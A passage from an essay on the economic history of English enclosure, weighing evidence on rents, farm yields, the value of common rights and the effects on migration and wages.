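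Wilson found that the average rent on the Adderley estate rose from 13.7 to 35 shillings an acre between 1787 and 1807, after adjusting for the cost of living. Over the same years, tenancies at will, which let a landlord raise the rent or remove the tenant at short notice, rose from 47 to 89 percent of recorded tenancies. Newcomers replaced most of the families who had paid the largest rents.

She concludes that Corbet was taking income from his tenants rather than sharing in higher productivity. Her evidence is indirect, because she has no data on crop yields and relies partly on the fact that house rents in the nearby town rose about as fast as farm rents. The 1807 survey also covers 38 percent less land than the 1787 survey, so the two averages may describe different farms.

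The biggest problem is the war with France, which raised grain prices. Rent is what remains after other costs, so it can rise much faster than prices. On a farm with £100 of produce and £30 of rent, a 30 percent rise in the price of grain would let the landlord double the rent if other costs stayed the same. Adjusting for the cost of living doesn't remove this effect. Wilson acknowledges the war and notes that a landlord as indebted as Corbet may not be typical.

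Still, rents at Adderley more than doubled on land that had been enclosed for centuries. A doubling of rents in an enclosed parish in the 1790s is therefore weak evidence that enclosure improved farming or that it moved income to landlords.

### Were the open farms a fair comparison?

Critics of Allen's 1982 article have focused on how Young picked his farms. Heldring and colleagues note that the only clue is a remark about meeting farmers at the York races, though Allen says they were landlords. Michael Turner, whose own estimates of the gain are much higher, found it hard to trust Young's data once Allen had shown that they implied lower yields on enclosed land.

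Turner's objection is weak, because a surprising result is not by itself a reason to reject the data. Allen replied to the other objection that a skewed sample would matter only if Young had picked unusually good open farms or unusually bad enclosed ones, which was unlikely because Young wanted enclosure to look good. But Young could have picked unusually good open farms unintentionally, because the landlords who were happy to discuss farming with him may have been keen improvers with better open fields than most.

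Young has defenders. *The Advent of the Sample Survey in the Social Sciences* (2001) traces the sample survey back to his work in 1768 and credits him with thinking about how to make it representative. In *Rehabilitating Arthur Young*, Brunt (2003) judges him an accurate source and his *Farmer's Tour* broadly representative, but the remark about the races comes from the *Northern Tour*.

A harder problem is that open and enclosed villages already differed before enclosure. By 1770, owners had been enclosing land for centuries, and they had the most reason to do it where open fields worked badly. So the villages that remained open may have been the ones where open fields worked best.

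Suppose five of ten villages are on wet clay and get 18 bushels of wheat an acre, while the other five have better soil and get 22. The clay villages choose to enclose, dig drains and also reach 22 bushels. Enclosure has raised their yields by 22 percent, but someone comparing the two groups afterwards would find no difference and could wrongly conclude that it had no effect. If enclosure would not have raised yields in the other five, its average effect across all ten is 11 percent.

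Allen adjusted for soil, but he had only four broad types, and his rainfall figures came from 20th-century maps. His south Midlands study separates clay from lighter soils, which helps, but villages within a district could still differ in ways that made some enclose first.

Comparisons also understate the effect of enclosure when villages counted as open were partly enclosed. If half the land in an "open" village already lies in private fields, comparing it with an enclosed village will show only about half the effect. Allen reduced this problem by putting partly open farms in their own category. They had the highest wheat yields of the three groups, at 25.8 bushels, which suggests that the differences had more to do with the farms' land than with enclosure.

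### What remains in dispute

Selection of this kind accounts for much of the gap between the high and low estimates. The 0.45 yield estimate applies mostly to parishes that were inclined to enclose and had something to gain. The average over all parishes in the same study is 75 to 78 percent lower, a yield gain of roughly 10 to 12 percent. Allen found that yields of all four crops were 6 to 15 percent higher in enclosed villages. Both sides' figures are therefore consistent with enclosure helping a lot in some places, especially on clay, and very little in others.

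Correcting for selection doesn't explain why the studies disagree about crops, because that correction alone shouldn't reverse the order of the crops. Allen found clear gains in barley and oats and almost none in wheat. Heldring and colleagues found a large gain in wheat, and gains in barley and oats too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Part of the reason may be that their yields come from the 1830s and from the whole country.

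The main disagreement is over whether open-field tenants were paying what their land was worth. Leaving tithes and taxes aside:

rise in rent = rise in the farm's surplus + fall in what the tenant keeps

Those who think enclosure raised output attribute most of the rent increase to that gain, while Allen attributes it to a transfer from tenants to landlords. The best evidence on the size of the increase comes from charity-owned land, where rents rose by about 25 percent, or £0.25 an acre, in the decade of enclosure. This is a problem for Allen's account, because tenants who had been paying a third of the surplus in rent should have faced a much larger increase. Charities may have been slow to raise rents, and some of the land used for comparison was probably enclosed already. But if the figure is even roughly right, landlords took far less from their tenants than Allen's 27 open farms imply.

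An increase that small could have come from either source. If land's share of income is 30 percent, an acre that rents for £1 produces about £3.33 worth of food. A 5 percent gain in productivity would add £0.17, which covers two-thirds of the rent increase, and the other third would come from the tenant's income. With a 2 percent gain, almost three-quarters would come from the tenant. A difference of about three percentage points therefore determines whether enclosure mainly created income or mainly moved it, and none of these studies can measure productivity that precisely. Allen's case that open-field farmers were productive is much better supported than his case that landlords took a large part of their income.

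Farm accounts could settle more of this if they recorded output, costs and rent on the same farm for several years before and after an Act. Historians would also need accounts from similar villages that enclosed later, to separate the effect of enclosure from that of grain prices. Estate rent books could provide another test. If tenants had been underpaying, rents should have risen most where the Act canceled a long lease, and least where the landlord could already raise the rent every year. If land simply became more productive, rents should have risen in both cases.

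Subletting could provide the most direct evidence. Rhodes's *Subletting in eighteenth-century England* sets out a way to reconstruct which tenants sublet their land and to whom, and tries it on two parishes. Where records survive of both the rent a tenant paid and the rent he charged his subtenant, the difference would show how far the landlord's rent was below the market. A farmer who paid ten shillings an acre and sublet the same land for twenty was paying half the market rent.

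## The case that enclosure made villagers dependent on wages

Even if landlords took little from their tenant farmers, enclosure could have hurt poorer villagers by taking away what they lived on besides wages. A family might keep a cow on the common, cut fuel on uncultivated land, and glean (pick up grain that harvesters had missed). It still needed paid work for most of the year, but these resources gave it an outside option. A family that lost them had to take the work on offer.

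People who disagreed about enclosure often agreed that it would make villagers depend on wages. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx quoted the 18th-century writer Richard Price, who feared that small farmers would become hired men and that there would be more labor "because there will be more compulsion to it." A defender of enclosure replied that if it did produce more labor, the nation should want it. Humphries (1990), in *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women*, quotes a similar view from Joseph Plymley, who surveyed farming in Shropshire and complained that the commons gave a laborer "a sort of independence" and led him to miss many days' work.

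Marx theorized that large farmers and manufacturers needed people who had to sell their labor, and people with enough land of their own didn't have to. Parliament had tried to stop the Tudor evictions, but by the 18th century, Marx wrote, the law had become "the instrument of the theft of the people's land." He also cited a Dr. Hunter, who reported long after most enclosure was over that a few acres with each cottage would make laborers "too independent" for the liking of landlords and farmers.

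These remarks are good evidence of what employers wanted, but they can't show how many villagers had any independence to lose. In *The Village Labourer, 1760–1832*, Hammond and Hammond (1912) thought most had some. In their account, enclosure turned the cottager from "a labourer with land" into a laborer without it. One of their examples is Sandy in Bedfordshire, where many villagers grew vegetables on small plots they owned. They kept cows on a boggy common and cut fern on the warren for bedding, which gave them manure for their gardens. After enclosure, each had an acre and a half instead, and they told Arthur Young they didn't know where their manure would come from.

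Neeson (1993), in *Commoners*, makes the stronger claim that people with common rights in Northamptonshire were peasants, not laborers. Some earned wages, but in her account their land and rights gave them a living that didn't depend on wages. Thompson (1991), in *Customs in Common*, says the living was meager, but that for part of their lives these villagers felt "self-determined" and in that sense free.

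### What the commons were worth

Humphries disputed the mainstream view that common rights mattered little to working people. She valued a right by the price villagers got when they sold it, rented it out, or sold what they got from it. Where they did none of these, she used the market price of something similar. By this method, turf that a family cut for its own fire is worth what the family would have paid for other fuel. That may overstate the benefit somewhat, since a family with free fuel probably burns more than it would buy.

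For fuel, the Hammonds used the household budgets that David Davies, a clergyman, published in 1795. Davies estimated that a man could cut nearly a year's supply of turf in a week, at a total cost of 10 shillings, mostly in lost wages. Five laborers' families at Sidlesham spent an average of £2 8s. a year on fuel. Cutting turf therefore saved a family about £1 18s. a year, or more if the man did it when he had no paid work.

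For gleaning, they cite a correspondent from Shropshire who thought a laborer's wife could gather three or four bushels of wheat. At 13s. 6d. a bushel, that was worth six or seven weeks of her husband's wages. But this was the very high price of the mid-1790s, and the wheat would have been worth much less in an ordinary year. Whatever the price, it would have fed the family for six to eight weeks, since they ate about half a bushel a week.

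The cow is the most disputed item. The usual estimate, which Tan (2002), in *The Bull is Half the Herd*, attributes to Humphries among others, is £7 to £10 a year, or half of what a man earned. Tan collected nine estimates from the 1790s and early 1800s. On average, a cow brought in £9.30 a year, so the usual figure is close to its revenue before costs. Hay and grazing took £3.75, which leaves £5.55. But a cow gives no milk until she has had a calf, and Tan assumes that only about two cows in three calved each year:

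average profit = 0.67 × £9.30 − £3.75 = £2.48

That was still close to seven weeks' wages, or 14 percent of a laborer's yearly income. The result depends heavily on the calving rate, a rule of thumb that Tan based partly on medieval surveys and modern herds in developing countries. Two Cheshire dairy farms had average calving rates of 80 and 90 percent in the 1750s and 1760s. At 85 percent, the profit would be about £4.15.

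| Resource | Value per year | Weeks of a laborer's wages |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on the common | £2.48 | 7 |
| Fuel from the waste, less the cost of cutting | £1.90 | 4 to 5 |
| Gleaned wheat at mid-1790s prices | £2.03 to £2.70 | 6 to 7 |

A household with all three would have had the equivalent of about a third of a laborer's yearly wage from sources other than his employer. The figures come from different places, and many households had only one or two of these resources. The full amount wasn't enough to live on, but it would have helped a family get through a winter without work or turn down a bad job, and the argument about independence depends only on that.

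Women and children did most of this work, so they lost the most when it ended. Humphries cites average earnings of £5.20 for women in four southeastern counties in 1801–05. Even on Tan's low estimate, a cow was worth almost half of that. A mother could milk a cow or gather fuel while looking after children and running the house, but a farmer who hired her would expect her in the field all day. Without the commons, she had to find paid work or rely on her husband's wage, and the family was in trouble if he lost his job.

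### The village bull

Tan also explains why a cottager with enough grass for a cow could still lose it. A cow had to mate to give milk, but a bull was far too expensive for someone with one or two cows. In Myddle in Shropshire, probate inventories from the late 17th century list two bulls and 73 cows. A bull's owner could have charged a cottager almost anything, because a cow that didn't calve cost more to feed than it brought in.

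Open-field villages solved this problem by requiring a landowner to provide a bull for everyone's cows. In 1740, a court fined Robert Ekins 13s. 4d. for failing to put one on the common. Tan estimates that the service cost the landowner about 7 shillings a year per cow and was free to the cottager. The herd also grazed with the bull for months, so a cow that miscarried had another chance to conceive.

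After enclosure, a cottager had to hire a bull for about 11 shillings. The bull spent much less time with the cow, and Tan puts the chance of a calf at one in two. On these assumptions, she calculates that the profit fell to £1.17. That figure should be about £0.65, because her listed costs add up to £3.99. She seems to have counted the £0.54 for the bull as about half a shilling.

This fits a case that puzzled Young at Baldon in Oxfordshire, where he met cottagers who still had their two to four acres but had stopped keeping cows. It also fits what happened at Aston-by-Budworth in Cheshire, where a landowner provided a bull and pasture for his tenants' cows after part of the common was gone. Twenty-one people in the parish still had herds of three cows or fewer until further enclosure in 1765 cut the number to six.

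A cow didn't make its owner fully independent, however. Hay accounted for £3.50 of the £3.75 it cost to keep one, and a cottager without a meadow had to buy it, perhaps from his employer. Robert Barclay, whom Humphries cites, recommended that farmers sell hay to their laborers because he thought a man who relied on a farmer for it would "keep more closely by his work."

### Legal rights and actual use

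The main challenge to this account is that most laborers may not have kept a cow before enclosure. Shaw-Taylor (2001), in *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat*, studied ten settlements in the south and east Midlands and found that most laborers there had no common rights before enclosure. He concludes that losing such rights can't have made them dependent on wages. He adds that craftsmen and traders were more likely than laborers to have dwellings that carried common rights, but most of them had none either. He knows of no positive evidence that laborers had held more of these dwellings in earlier times.

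Clark and Clark reach a similar conclusion from much broader evidence. By 1600, most common land already had limits on grazing that excluded anyone without a formal right. A cow also cost about £10, more than half a laborer's yearly wage, so many of the poorest families couldn't have bought one even if the village had let them graze it.

Shaw-Taylor's evidence is much more systematic than the Hammonds' examples, but it measures who had a legal right to graze, not who grazed. Thompson traces the difference to court decisions beginning with Gateward's Case in the early 17th century. Judges ruled that common rights came only with particular land or old houses, so people couldn't claim them just because they lived in a village. Village by-laws were often vaguer and might refer to "inhabitants" or "parishioners." A laborer could therefore graze a cow on the common for years, with the neighbors'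 knowledge, without appearing in any list of people with common rights.

Some evidence suggests that enclosure made villagers dependent on wages. Young's 1808 report described an inquiry, covering 1,600 miles of travel, which found that cottagers had often kept cows without a legal right to the grazing. They got no compensation when they lost it. At March in Cambridgeshire, twenty families had lived entirely off dairy cows that they kept on hired grazing. After enclosure, they became day laborers or left. At Eaton in Bedfordshire, people who sold fish and gingerbread from carts had kept their horses on the common without any right to.

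Nobody knows how common such cases were. Young was then campaigning for the poor to have land for cows, although he also warned that villagers' accounts of advantages they had lost "are not to be credited." Villages also had good reasons to keep out extra animals. According to Tan, they branded livestock and fined people 3 to 15 shillings, up to two weeks' wages, for grazing too many. Unlicensed grazing was probably easiest on large, rough wastes and hardest on the crowded pastures of the Midlands, where Shaw-Taylor's villages were. Thompson himself wrote that his evidence added little to the debate over how enclosure affected the growth of a wage-earning class.

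Manor court records could help show whether laborers grazed animals on the common without the right to do so. If a court fined the same laborers a few pence every year, the fine was effectively a fee for grazing. Rare, heavy fines would suggest that the village kept them out. Where a herdsman's accounts survive, historians could also compare the number of cows he looked after for each household with the number it had a right to graze.

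### Commoners and laborers

Another problem is that Shaw-Taylor counted people who were already laborers, while the claim that enclosure created laborers is about people who weren't laborers yet. In a parish of 100 families, 60 might live on wages and have no common rights, and another 25 mainly on a few acres and a cow. If enclosure forces 20 of those 25 into full-time wage work, the number of families dependent on wages rises by a third, even though no laborer has lost a right.

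Neeson's work is mostly about families like those 25. Her thesis, *Common right and enclosure in eighteenth-century Northamptonshire*, reports that in many parishes two-thirds of commoners sold some or all of their land at enclosure or left the holdings they rented. *Enclosure stories* (McDonagh and Daniels, 2012) cites her estimate that enclosure dispossessed 49 percent of the county's landholders. She found that the number of small landowners fell by only 21 percent, possibly because newcomers replaced many of the people who left. Humphries cites Michael Turner's finding that in several Buckinghamshire villages, tradespeople and professionals from the towns bought out smallholders, so the sizes of holdings hardly changed even though the owners did.

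These figures seriously weaken the view that enclosure took little from the poor, but they don't show how many people came to depend on wages. Someone who sold two of their five acres still had three, and a tenant who left might have rented a farm in the next parish. The Hammonds do quote an account of Merton in Oxfordshire, where the Act canceled the leases and landlords combined small farms into a few large ones. Within a few years, the former tenants had become laborers and then applied for poor relief. But these families mainly lost their farms, which an owner could have merged when the leases ended even if the village had kept its common.

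To measure the effect, historians would need to follow named families from before an enclosure Act to at least ten years after it, using lists of commoners, tax records and the occupations in parish registers. They would also need to follow similar families in villages that were not enclosed, because small farmers were giving up there too.

### Pasture and fuel

Families that could never afford a cow could still cut turf or gather sticks for fuel, which required no hay and often no land or common-right cottage. Shaw-Taylor's finding about pasture therefore doesn't show that laborers lost nothing. For the poorest households, the most likely loss was probably fuel.

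How much villagers lost from enclosure depended on where they lived. According to Neeson's thesis, landless people gathered firewood and furze in royal forests, fens and parishes with large wastes. Humphries cites a survey of several Yorkshire townships in which every established household had access to the waste. But much of the Midlands had very little waste, and a 17th-century writer thought Northamptonshire had less than any other county. Clark and Clark estimate that only 4 percent of English land was waste open to the landless, which suggests that most laborers didn't live near much of it. That percentage doesn't measure how valuable the waste was to laborers who did live near it, because a few acres of gorse could heat several cottages even though they could feed hardly any cows.

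Some villages also restricted who could take fuel. In 1740, the manor court at Raunds in Northamptonshire banned people who had come from another parish with a settlement certificate from cutting furze or gleaning. The certificate made their old parish responsible for their poor relief.

Gleaning is a weaker part of the case against enclosure, because families gleaned on other people's land after harvest and could do so whether or not it was enclosed. In 1788, the Court of Common Pleas ruled against Mary Houghton, a shoemaker's wife who had gleaned at Timworth in Suffolk. One of the judges, Lord Loughborough, said that a right to glean was "inconsistent with the nature of property." But Houghton had gleaned in fields that were already enclosed, and Thompson found that people continued to glean widely well into the 19th century. Enclosure would have ended gleaning where farmers turned cropland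 into pasture. Elsewhere, better harvesting and less tolerant farmers were probably bigger threats.

Household budgets could show how much the loss of fuel mattered. If enclosure deprived laborers of free fuel, their families should have spent more on fuel in enclosed parishes than in open ones where coal cost about the same. Parish poor relief accounts might be even more useful, because they would show whether a parish started buying coal for the poor soon after its common waste was enclosed.

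### When villagers came to depend on wages

The Acts of Parliament also came too late to have created the class of people who lived on wages in southern and eastern England, though they could have enlarged it. Shaw-Taylor (2011), in *The rise of agrarian capitalism and the decline of family farming*, argues that capitalist farming, which relied on hired labor, was dominant in those regions by 1700. The main wave of Acts began half a century later.

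This is less of a problem for Marx than for the Hammonds. Marx thought England's independent small farmers had disappeared by about 1750, before most of the Acts, and much of his chapter is about Tudor evictions. McDonagh and Daniels cite evidence of such evictions. An official inquiry in 1607 found that landowners in Northamptonshire had enclosed more than 27,000 acres and evicted almost 1,500 people since 1578. Thompson criticized the Hammonds for concentrating on Parliamentary enclosure, which he described as the last stage of several centuries of change. He once taught that by the late 18th century the open village was a husk "whose kernel had been eaten by money from within." Later research, including Neeson's, persuaded him that in many villages the commons still provided a real part of people's living.

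Clark and Clark found little common land in 1600 beyond what Parliament later enclosed. If they are right, 17th-century enclosure can't have taken much from anyone, and other changes must have produced most of the laborers of 1700. Landlords were merging small farms, and population growth left more children with no prospect of inheriting land. But this estimate is hard to reconcile with local evidence that owners enclosed a great deal of land without Acts of Parliament.

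The date of 1700 also depends on how historians recognize a capitalist farm. Many judge by how much of the work hired laborers did. Rhodes (2019), in *Agrarian Capitalism in England c.1700 to c.1850*, tested this measure by linking farms to households in the 1851 census, and found that farmers hired more or fewer workers as their families changed. A couple with small children might need two hired men, then none once their sons were old enough to plow. Farmers also changed the size of their farms by subletting land as their families grew or shrank. Rhodes concludes that hired labor isn't a reliable measure of capitalist farming.

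That is a strong objection to classifying a single farm from one year's records. It matters less for a whole region, where some families always have young children and others have grown sons, so the differences should partly cancel out. It also matters less for the question of dependence, because a laborer with no land needs wages whether the farmer hires him because the farm is a large business or because the farmer's sons are still too young to work.

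Parliamentary enclosure may have mattered more in northern England, where large wastes survived longer and where Shaw-Taylor finds that capitalist farming came later. But his count of common rights covers only the south and east Midlands. A similar count for northern parishes, and for forest and fen villages, would show whether laborers there had more to lose.

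## Where displaced workers went and what happened to wages

Marx thought that enclosure, by taking away people's land and common rights, had supplied many of the workers "for the needs of industry." The economist Maurice Dobb made a similar argument in 1946. J. D. Chambers rejected it in a 1953 article, *Enclosure and Labour Supply in the Industrial Revolution*, and most historians came to agree with him.

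Chambers held that enclosed farms needed more workers because they produced more and used methods that took more labor. In his view, factory workers came from a population that was growing anyway. He also claimed that population grew faster in villages Parliament had enclosed than in villages that still had common land, which would be unexpected if enclosure was driving people out.

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts challenged this in 1978. According to *Parliamentary Enclosure and Uprooted Labor*, a summary of his article, Chambers was wrong about the faster growth of enclosed villages and had too little evidence that the extra people there worked on improvements connected with enclosure. Across counties, Crafts found a small link between enclosure and people moving away. Heldring and colleagues say he based this on the 1841 census, in which enclosed villages had a smaller share of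 residents born outside the county. This evidence is indirect, because a village can attract few newcomers without losing many of its own people.

### Jobs on the land

Enclosure can't have emptied the countryside as a whole, because the number of men working on farms grew. Allen estimates that England and Wales had 612,000 in 1750, 643,000 in 1800 and 985,000 in 1850 (cited in Duan 2024, *Greater Land Size but also Inequality?*).

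Shaw-Taylor gives the share of men who worked in farming in *How important was agriculture before and during the Industrial Revolution?* The figures come from baptism registers, wills and probate inventories, corrected because farmers were 20 times more likely than laborers to leave a will or inventory. The share fell from 64 percent in 1601 to 47 percent in 1701 and 43 percent in 1761. It then stayed about the same for half a century before falling to 28 percent by 1851.

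Agriculture's share of the workforce fell substantially before the main wave of enclosure Acts and again after it, but hardly changed while Parliament was passing most of them. This counts against the idea that Parliamentary enclosure moved workers from farms to factories, though earlier evictions could still have contributed to the 17th-century fall.

The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, though neither shows a decline in the number of farm workers. The population grew by about half between 1761 and the 1810s, so if the share of men in farming was steady, the number of farm workers must have grown by about half too. Allen's estimates show a rise of only 5 percent between 1750 and 1800.

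A rise in the number of farm workers doesn't mean that Chambers was right. Farmers may have hired more men because enclosed farms needed them, which should have pushed wages up. Or more men may have been competing for work, and farmers hired some of them because they were cheap. Historians need to know what happened to wages and unemployment to tell which explanation is right.

### Who went north

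In *Enclosure and the Yeoman*, Allen argued that enclosure and the growth of large farms left the south Midlands with more workers than its farms could use. Most of the new factories were in the north, but he found that "southern labor did not flow there." In *Engels' pause* (2009), he noted that one reason was poor relief, which supported men who stayed in their villages.

Heldring and colleagues studied the whole country, comparing each person's parish of birth with their place of residence in the 1851 census. They counted how many migrants from each parish had gone to the industrial north, defined as Lancashire, Cheshire and the West Riding of Yorkshire. About 40 percent of parishes had sent nobody there. The researchers ranked the others by the share of their migrants who had gone north, and the top group made up about 5 percent of all parishes. A parish with an enclosure Act was 3 percentage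 points more likely to be in that group. The result was the same when they compared migration to the north with migration to London.

Their explanation is mostly geographical. People tended to move short distances, so migrants to the northern towns came mainly from neighboring counties such as Lincolnshire, while southerners who moved were more likely to go to London. Parliamentary enclosure happened to be more common in the Midlands and the north. A village in Nottinghamshire was closer to Manchester than one in Kent, with or without an enclosure Act.

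If distance explains the whole difference, enclosure had no effect on where people went. The instrumental-variable estimates are similar but larger. That would be evidence against the distance explanation if the pass rate of enclosure bills were unrelated to a parish's distance from Lancashire. But the pass rate is an average over several hundred neighboring parishes, so it could easily vary from north to south.

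Marx also expected these migrants to become factory workers. Heldring and colleagues found that migrants from enclosed parishes were no more likely than other migrants to work in manufacturing. The same was true of those who had gone north.

The paper still concludes that enclosure "did differentially push people off the land." Its main results don't support this, because they measure where migrants went and what work they did, not how many people left. On these measures, a parish that lost five people, four of them to Leeds, would rank above one that lost 200 people, half of them to Manchester.

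The 1851 census was also taken too late to provide much evidence about the generation that enclosure affected directly. Someone who was 30 in 1851 was born in 1821, after Parliament had passed most of the enclosure Acts. Most people who lost a cow or a few acres in the 1770s were dead by 1851, and if they had moved to Bolton, their children born there count as locals.

Some villagers may have found industrial work without moving. In the 1831 census, an average of 3 percent of men over 20 worked in manufacturing, and the share was about 1 percentage point higher in enclosed parishes. In an average parish of 200 men, that would mean eight manufacturing workers instead of six. In 1838, 2.6 percent of parishes had a textile mill, and enclosed parishes were 0.7 percentage points more likely to have one.

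Heldring and colleagues describe both differences as increases of about a third, although the increase for mills is closer to a quarter. Both differences remain after the researchers adjust for other parish characteristics. But the differences could reflect where the enclosed parishes were, or industry could have encouraged enclosure, since a growing town made nearby land more valuable. Even if enclosure caused the whole difference, two extra jobs among 200 men would not have employed many of the people who lost their land.

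### What a day's wage leaves out

Most of the evidence on farm pay is about daily or weekly wages, which are only part of what a family lived on:

household income = daily wage × days worked + earnings of other family members + goods from the commons or the employer

Suppose a laborer earns 15 pence a day for 260 days, or £16.25 a year, and gets another £4 from keeping a cow and gathering fuel on the common. After enclosure he earns 16 pence a day for 280 days, or £18.67, and gets nothing from the common. His daily wage has risen 7 percent and his yearly earnings 15 percent. But he works 20 more days and his total income has fallen 8 percent, so a historian who knew only the daily wage would wrongly conclude that he was better off.

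Even the daily wage is poorly documented for the years when enclosure was most common. Clark, in *Farm Wages and Living Standards in the Industrial Revolution*, pointed out that the only national series for 1770 to 1849 was A. L. Bowley's, published in 1898. For the years before 1824, Bowley had relied heavily on estimating missing years from the years on either side. Clark compiled a new series, and in Clark (2006), *The long march of history*, he covered 1209 to 1869, including how much a day's wage could buy. This gives a much better picture of how farm wages changed nationally, but a national average combines enclosed villages with open ones, so it can't show whether enclosure affected wages.

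The number of days worked is even less certain. Duan lists estimates for male farm workers that range from 231 to 260 days a year in 1750, and from about 300 to 343 in 1800. The historian Hans-Joachim Voth estimates that the working year grew by 48 percent between those dates, then shrank by 20 percent by 1830. If he is right, a laborer whose daily wage stayed the same would have earned nearly 50 percent more a year in 1800 than in 1750, entirely by working more days.

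Pay and employment also varied with the seasons. Yamamoto (2014), in *Staying or Leaving?*, quotes parishes' replies to an 1832 government questionnaire. At Great Faringdon in Berkshire, a laborer earned 12 shillings a week with beer during haymaking and up to 20 at harvest, but 8 or 9 in winter, without beer. At Iddesleigh in Devon, about six men were out of work in summer and twice as many in winter, when the parish employed them on its roads.

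The historian K. D. M. Snell argued that farm work became less secure and more seasonal, so laborers spent more of the year unemployed. In Snell (2012), *Agricultural seasonal unemployment, the standard of living, and women's work, 1690–1860*, a chapter first published in 1985, he criticized other historians for treating the extent of unemployment as unknowable. He drew on the examinations that parishes held when people asked for poor relief. These records can show when in the year people tended to lose their jobs, but they leave out everyone who never asked for help, so they can't show how many days a typical laborer worked.

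It is also unclear how much of this insecurity came from enclosure. Many farm workers had lived with the farmer as servants, hired by the year and paid partly in food and lodging. When food prices rose, farmers had a reason to hire laborers by the day instead, whether or not they had enclosed their land.

### Northern and southern wages

In 1852 the agricultural writer James Caird published a map that divided England into a high-wage north and a low-wage south. The difference was fairly new. In county figures that Duan collected, male farm workers in the north earned 11 percent less a day than those in the south in 1750–70, but 14 percent more in 1771–95 and 12 percent more in 1796–1824. The gap disappeared briefly around 1830, then returned.

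Enclosure can't easily explain this, because Parliament enclosed land in both regions. Northern farmers had to compete with factories for workers, while the only large industrial center in the south was London. So the effect of an enclosure Act on a laborer probably depended a great deal on who else was hiring nearby. A family that lost its cow near Leeds had far more employers to turn to than a similar family in Sussex.

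Unemployment followed the same pattern. Yamamoto used about 1,200 replies to the 1832 questionnaire to estimate the share of men out of work in each region. The share was highest in the southeast, while the north had almost full employment. These rates probably understate unemployment among laborers, because Yamamoto divided the number of unemployed laborers by all men aged 20 or over, including farmers and shopkeepers.

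Southern pay may not have been as low as it looked. Yamamoto argues that southern farmers more often gave their workers beer or cider, which wage figures usually omit. Clark's national wage series excludes farms that provided beer, which he valued at about 10 percent of a laborer's wages outside harvest. That is close to the difference between northern and southern pay, so drink could account for much of the gap if it was common in the south and rare in the north. This would help explain why more southerners didn't leave. But only workers with jobs received beer, and unemployment was the bigger problem in the south.

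### Enclosure and women's pay

One study has tried to measure the effect of enclosure on women's pay directly. There is reason to expect a negative effect, because farms that switched to grain needed fewer dairymaids, and men who had lost their common rights competed with women for casual work. The historian Joyce Burnette's research on farm accounts, which Duan cites, found that women earned 60 percent as much as men per day in the 1740s and 46 percent in the late 1840s.

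In a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Duan examines how much enclosure contributed to this decline. Duan uses 351 records of women's pay and 83 existing estimates of the pay ratio, averaged into 109 observations by county and period, to test whether the ratio was lower where Parliament had enclosed more land.

Enclosure's estimated effect on women's pay relative to men's is small. Women's pay fell from 73 percent of men's in 1750–70 to 36 percent in 1796–1824, and Duan attributes 2.2 percentage points of this fall, or about 6 percent, to enclosure. Removing one unusual observation from Bedfordshire, where women apparently earned more than men, reduces enclosure's contribution to 1.5 percent of the fall. Changing the assumption about how many days men worked raises it to 7 percent.

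The starting figure of 73 percent is unreliable because it comes from only six observations, all from the north. Duan also treats the results as proof that enclosure lowered women's relative pay, but the statistical test shows only that the link between enclosure and relative pay changed after 1750–70. In that first period, counties with more enclosure had much higher relative pay for women, and in later periods this link disappeared. The test doesn't show that enclosure reduced women's pay in any period, and when Duan estimated a single effect for the whole century, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

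The pay ratio can also miss the main loss, which is fewer weeks of work. At the Oakes, a farm near Sheffield whose accounts Burnette studied, men worked all year, but women worked only during the short hay harvest. A woman whose work shrank from forty weeks to four would lose most of her yearly wages even if her daily wage stayed the same.

### Engels' pause

The larger argument about wages concerns the whole British economy. Allen used the term "Engels' pause" for a period in the early 19th century when workers produced more but their real wages, meaning what their pay could buy, barely rose. He named it after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Allen's estimates of yearly growth show when it happened:

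| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

In Allen's model, wages lagged behind output until enough capital had accumulated, around the middle of the nineteenth century. New machines made capital more profitable, and the profit rate rose from about 10 percent to over 20. Industry needed far more investment than before, and the savings for it came mainly from owners' profits. Allen didn't blame enclosure for the lag in wages. He thought agriculture, with 36 percent of the workforce in 1801, was too small for surplus farm workers to have held down wages across the economy.

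His figures also give little support to the idea that landowners took the gains. Labor's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late 18th century to about half in the mid-19th, while the share going to profits rose from 20 percent to over 40 and the share going to rent gradually declined. Landlords could still have gained at the expense of people in their own parishes, but nationally they were losing income share to industrialists. The timing also counts against blaming enclosure, since Parliament had already passed many enclosure Acts before 1800, when wages were growing slightly faster than output.

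Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, argues that the pause in real wage growth was much milder than Allen thought. In Allen's best-known comparison, output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose only 12 percent. Crafts recalculated the growth in output per worker as 39 percent, using Allen's own method, and the growth in real wages as 18 percent, using Allen's own price index. With newer data on output, he found that output per worker rose 16 percent between 1770 and 1820 and real wages rose 12 percent. Wages then fell further behind, but by 1850 they had almost caught up.

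Crafts also disputes that labor's share fell, because the goods workers made became cheaper relative to the goods they bought. Suppose a weaver earns £20 a year and the price of bread stays the same, so his living standard does too. If the price of cloth falls by a fifth, his employer has to sell 25 percent more cloth to cover his wage. The weaver's share of what he produces can therefore hold steady even if he produces more and eats no better. Something like this happened in Britain as cotton goods became cheaper. After allowing for it, Crafts estimates that labor's share rose slightly, from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860. The share going to profits still grew, but because the share going to rent fell.

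### The optimists' case

Some historians think workers did considerably better than either Allen or Crafts suggests. Clark's figures show real wages rising 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, more than output per worker rose. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf put the wage rise at 35 percent, slightly less than the rise in output. Allen replied that Clark's price index was better than earlier ones in some respects and worse in others, and that even Clark's figures showed a pause in wage growth. Crafts saw no good reason to prefer either of the higher estimates.

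The evidence for the optimists' view is stronger after about 1820. Even Allen's figures show real wages rising by 0.86 percent a year between 1830 and 1860, or about 29 percent in total. The disagreement is mostly about the earlier decades, when many villagers also lost their land or common rights. By Allen's figures, someone who left an enclosed village at 25 in 1800 was 55 when wages clearly began to improve, though by Clark's, a worker of that generation could have seen a large improvement.

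None of these wage figures includes income from the commons, but the omission matters less for national averages if most laborers had little access to common land.

### Population, war and spinning

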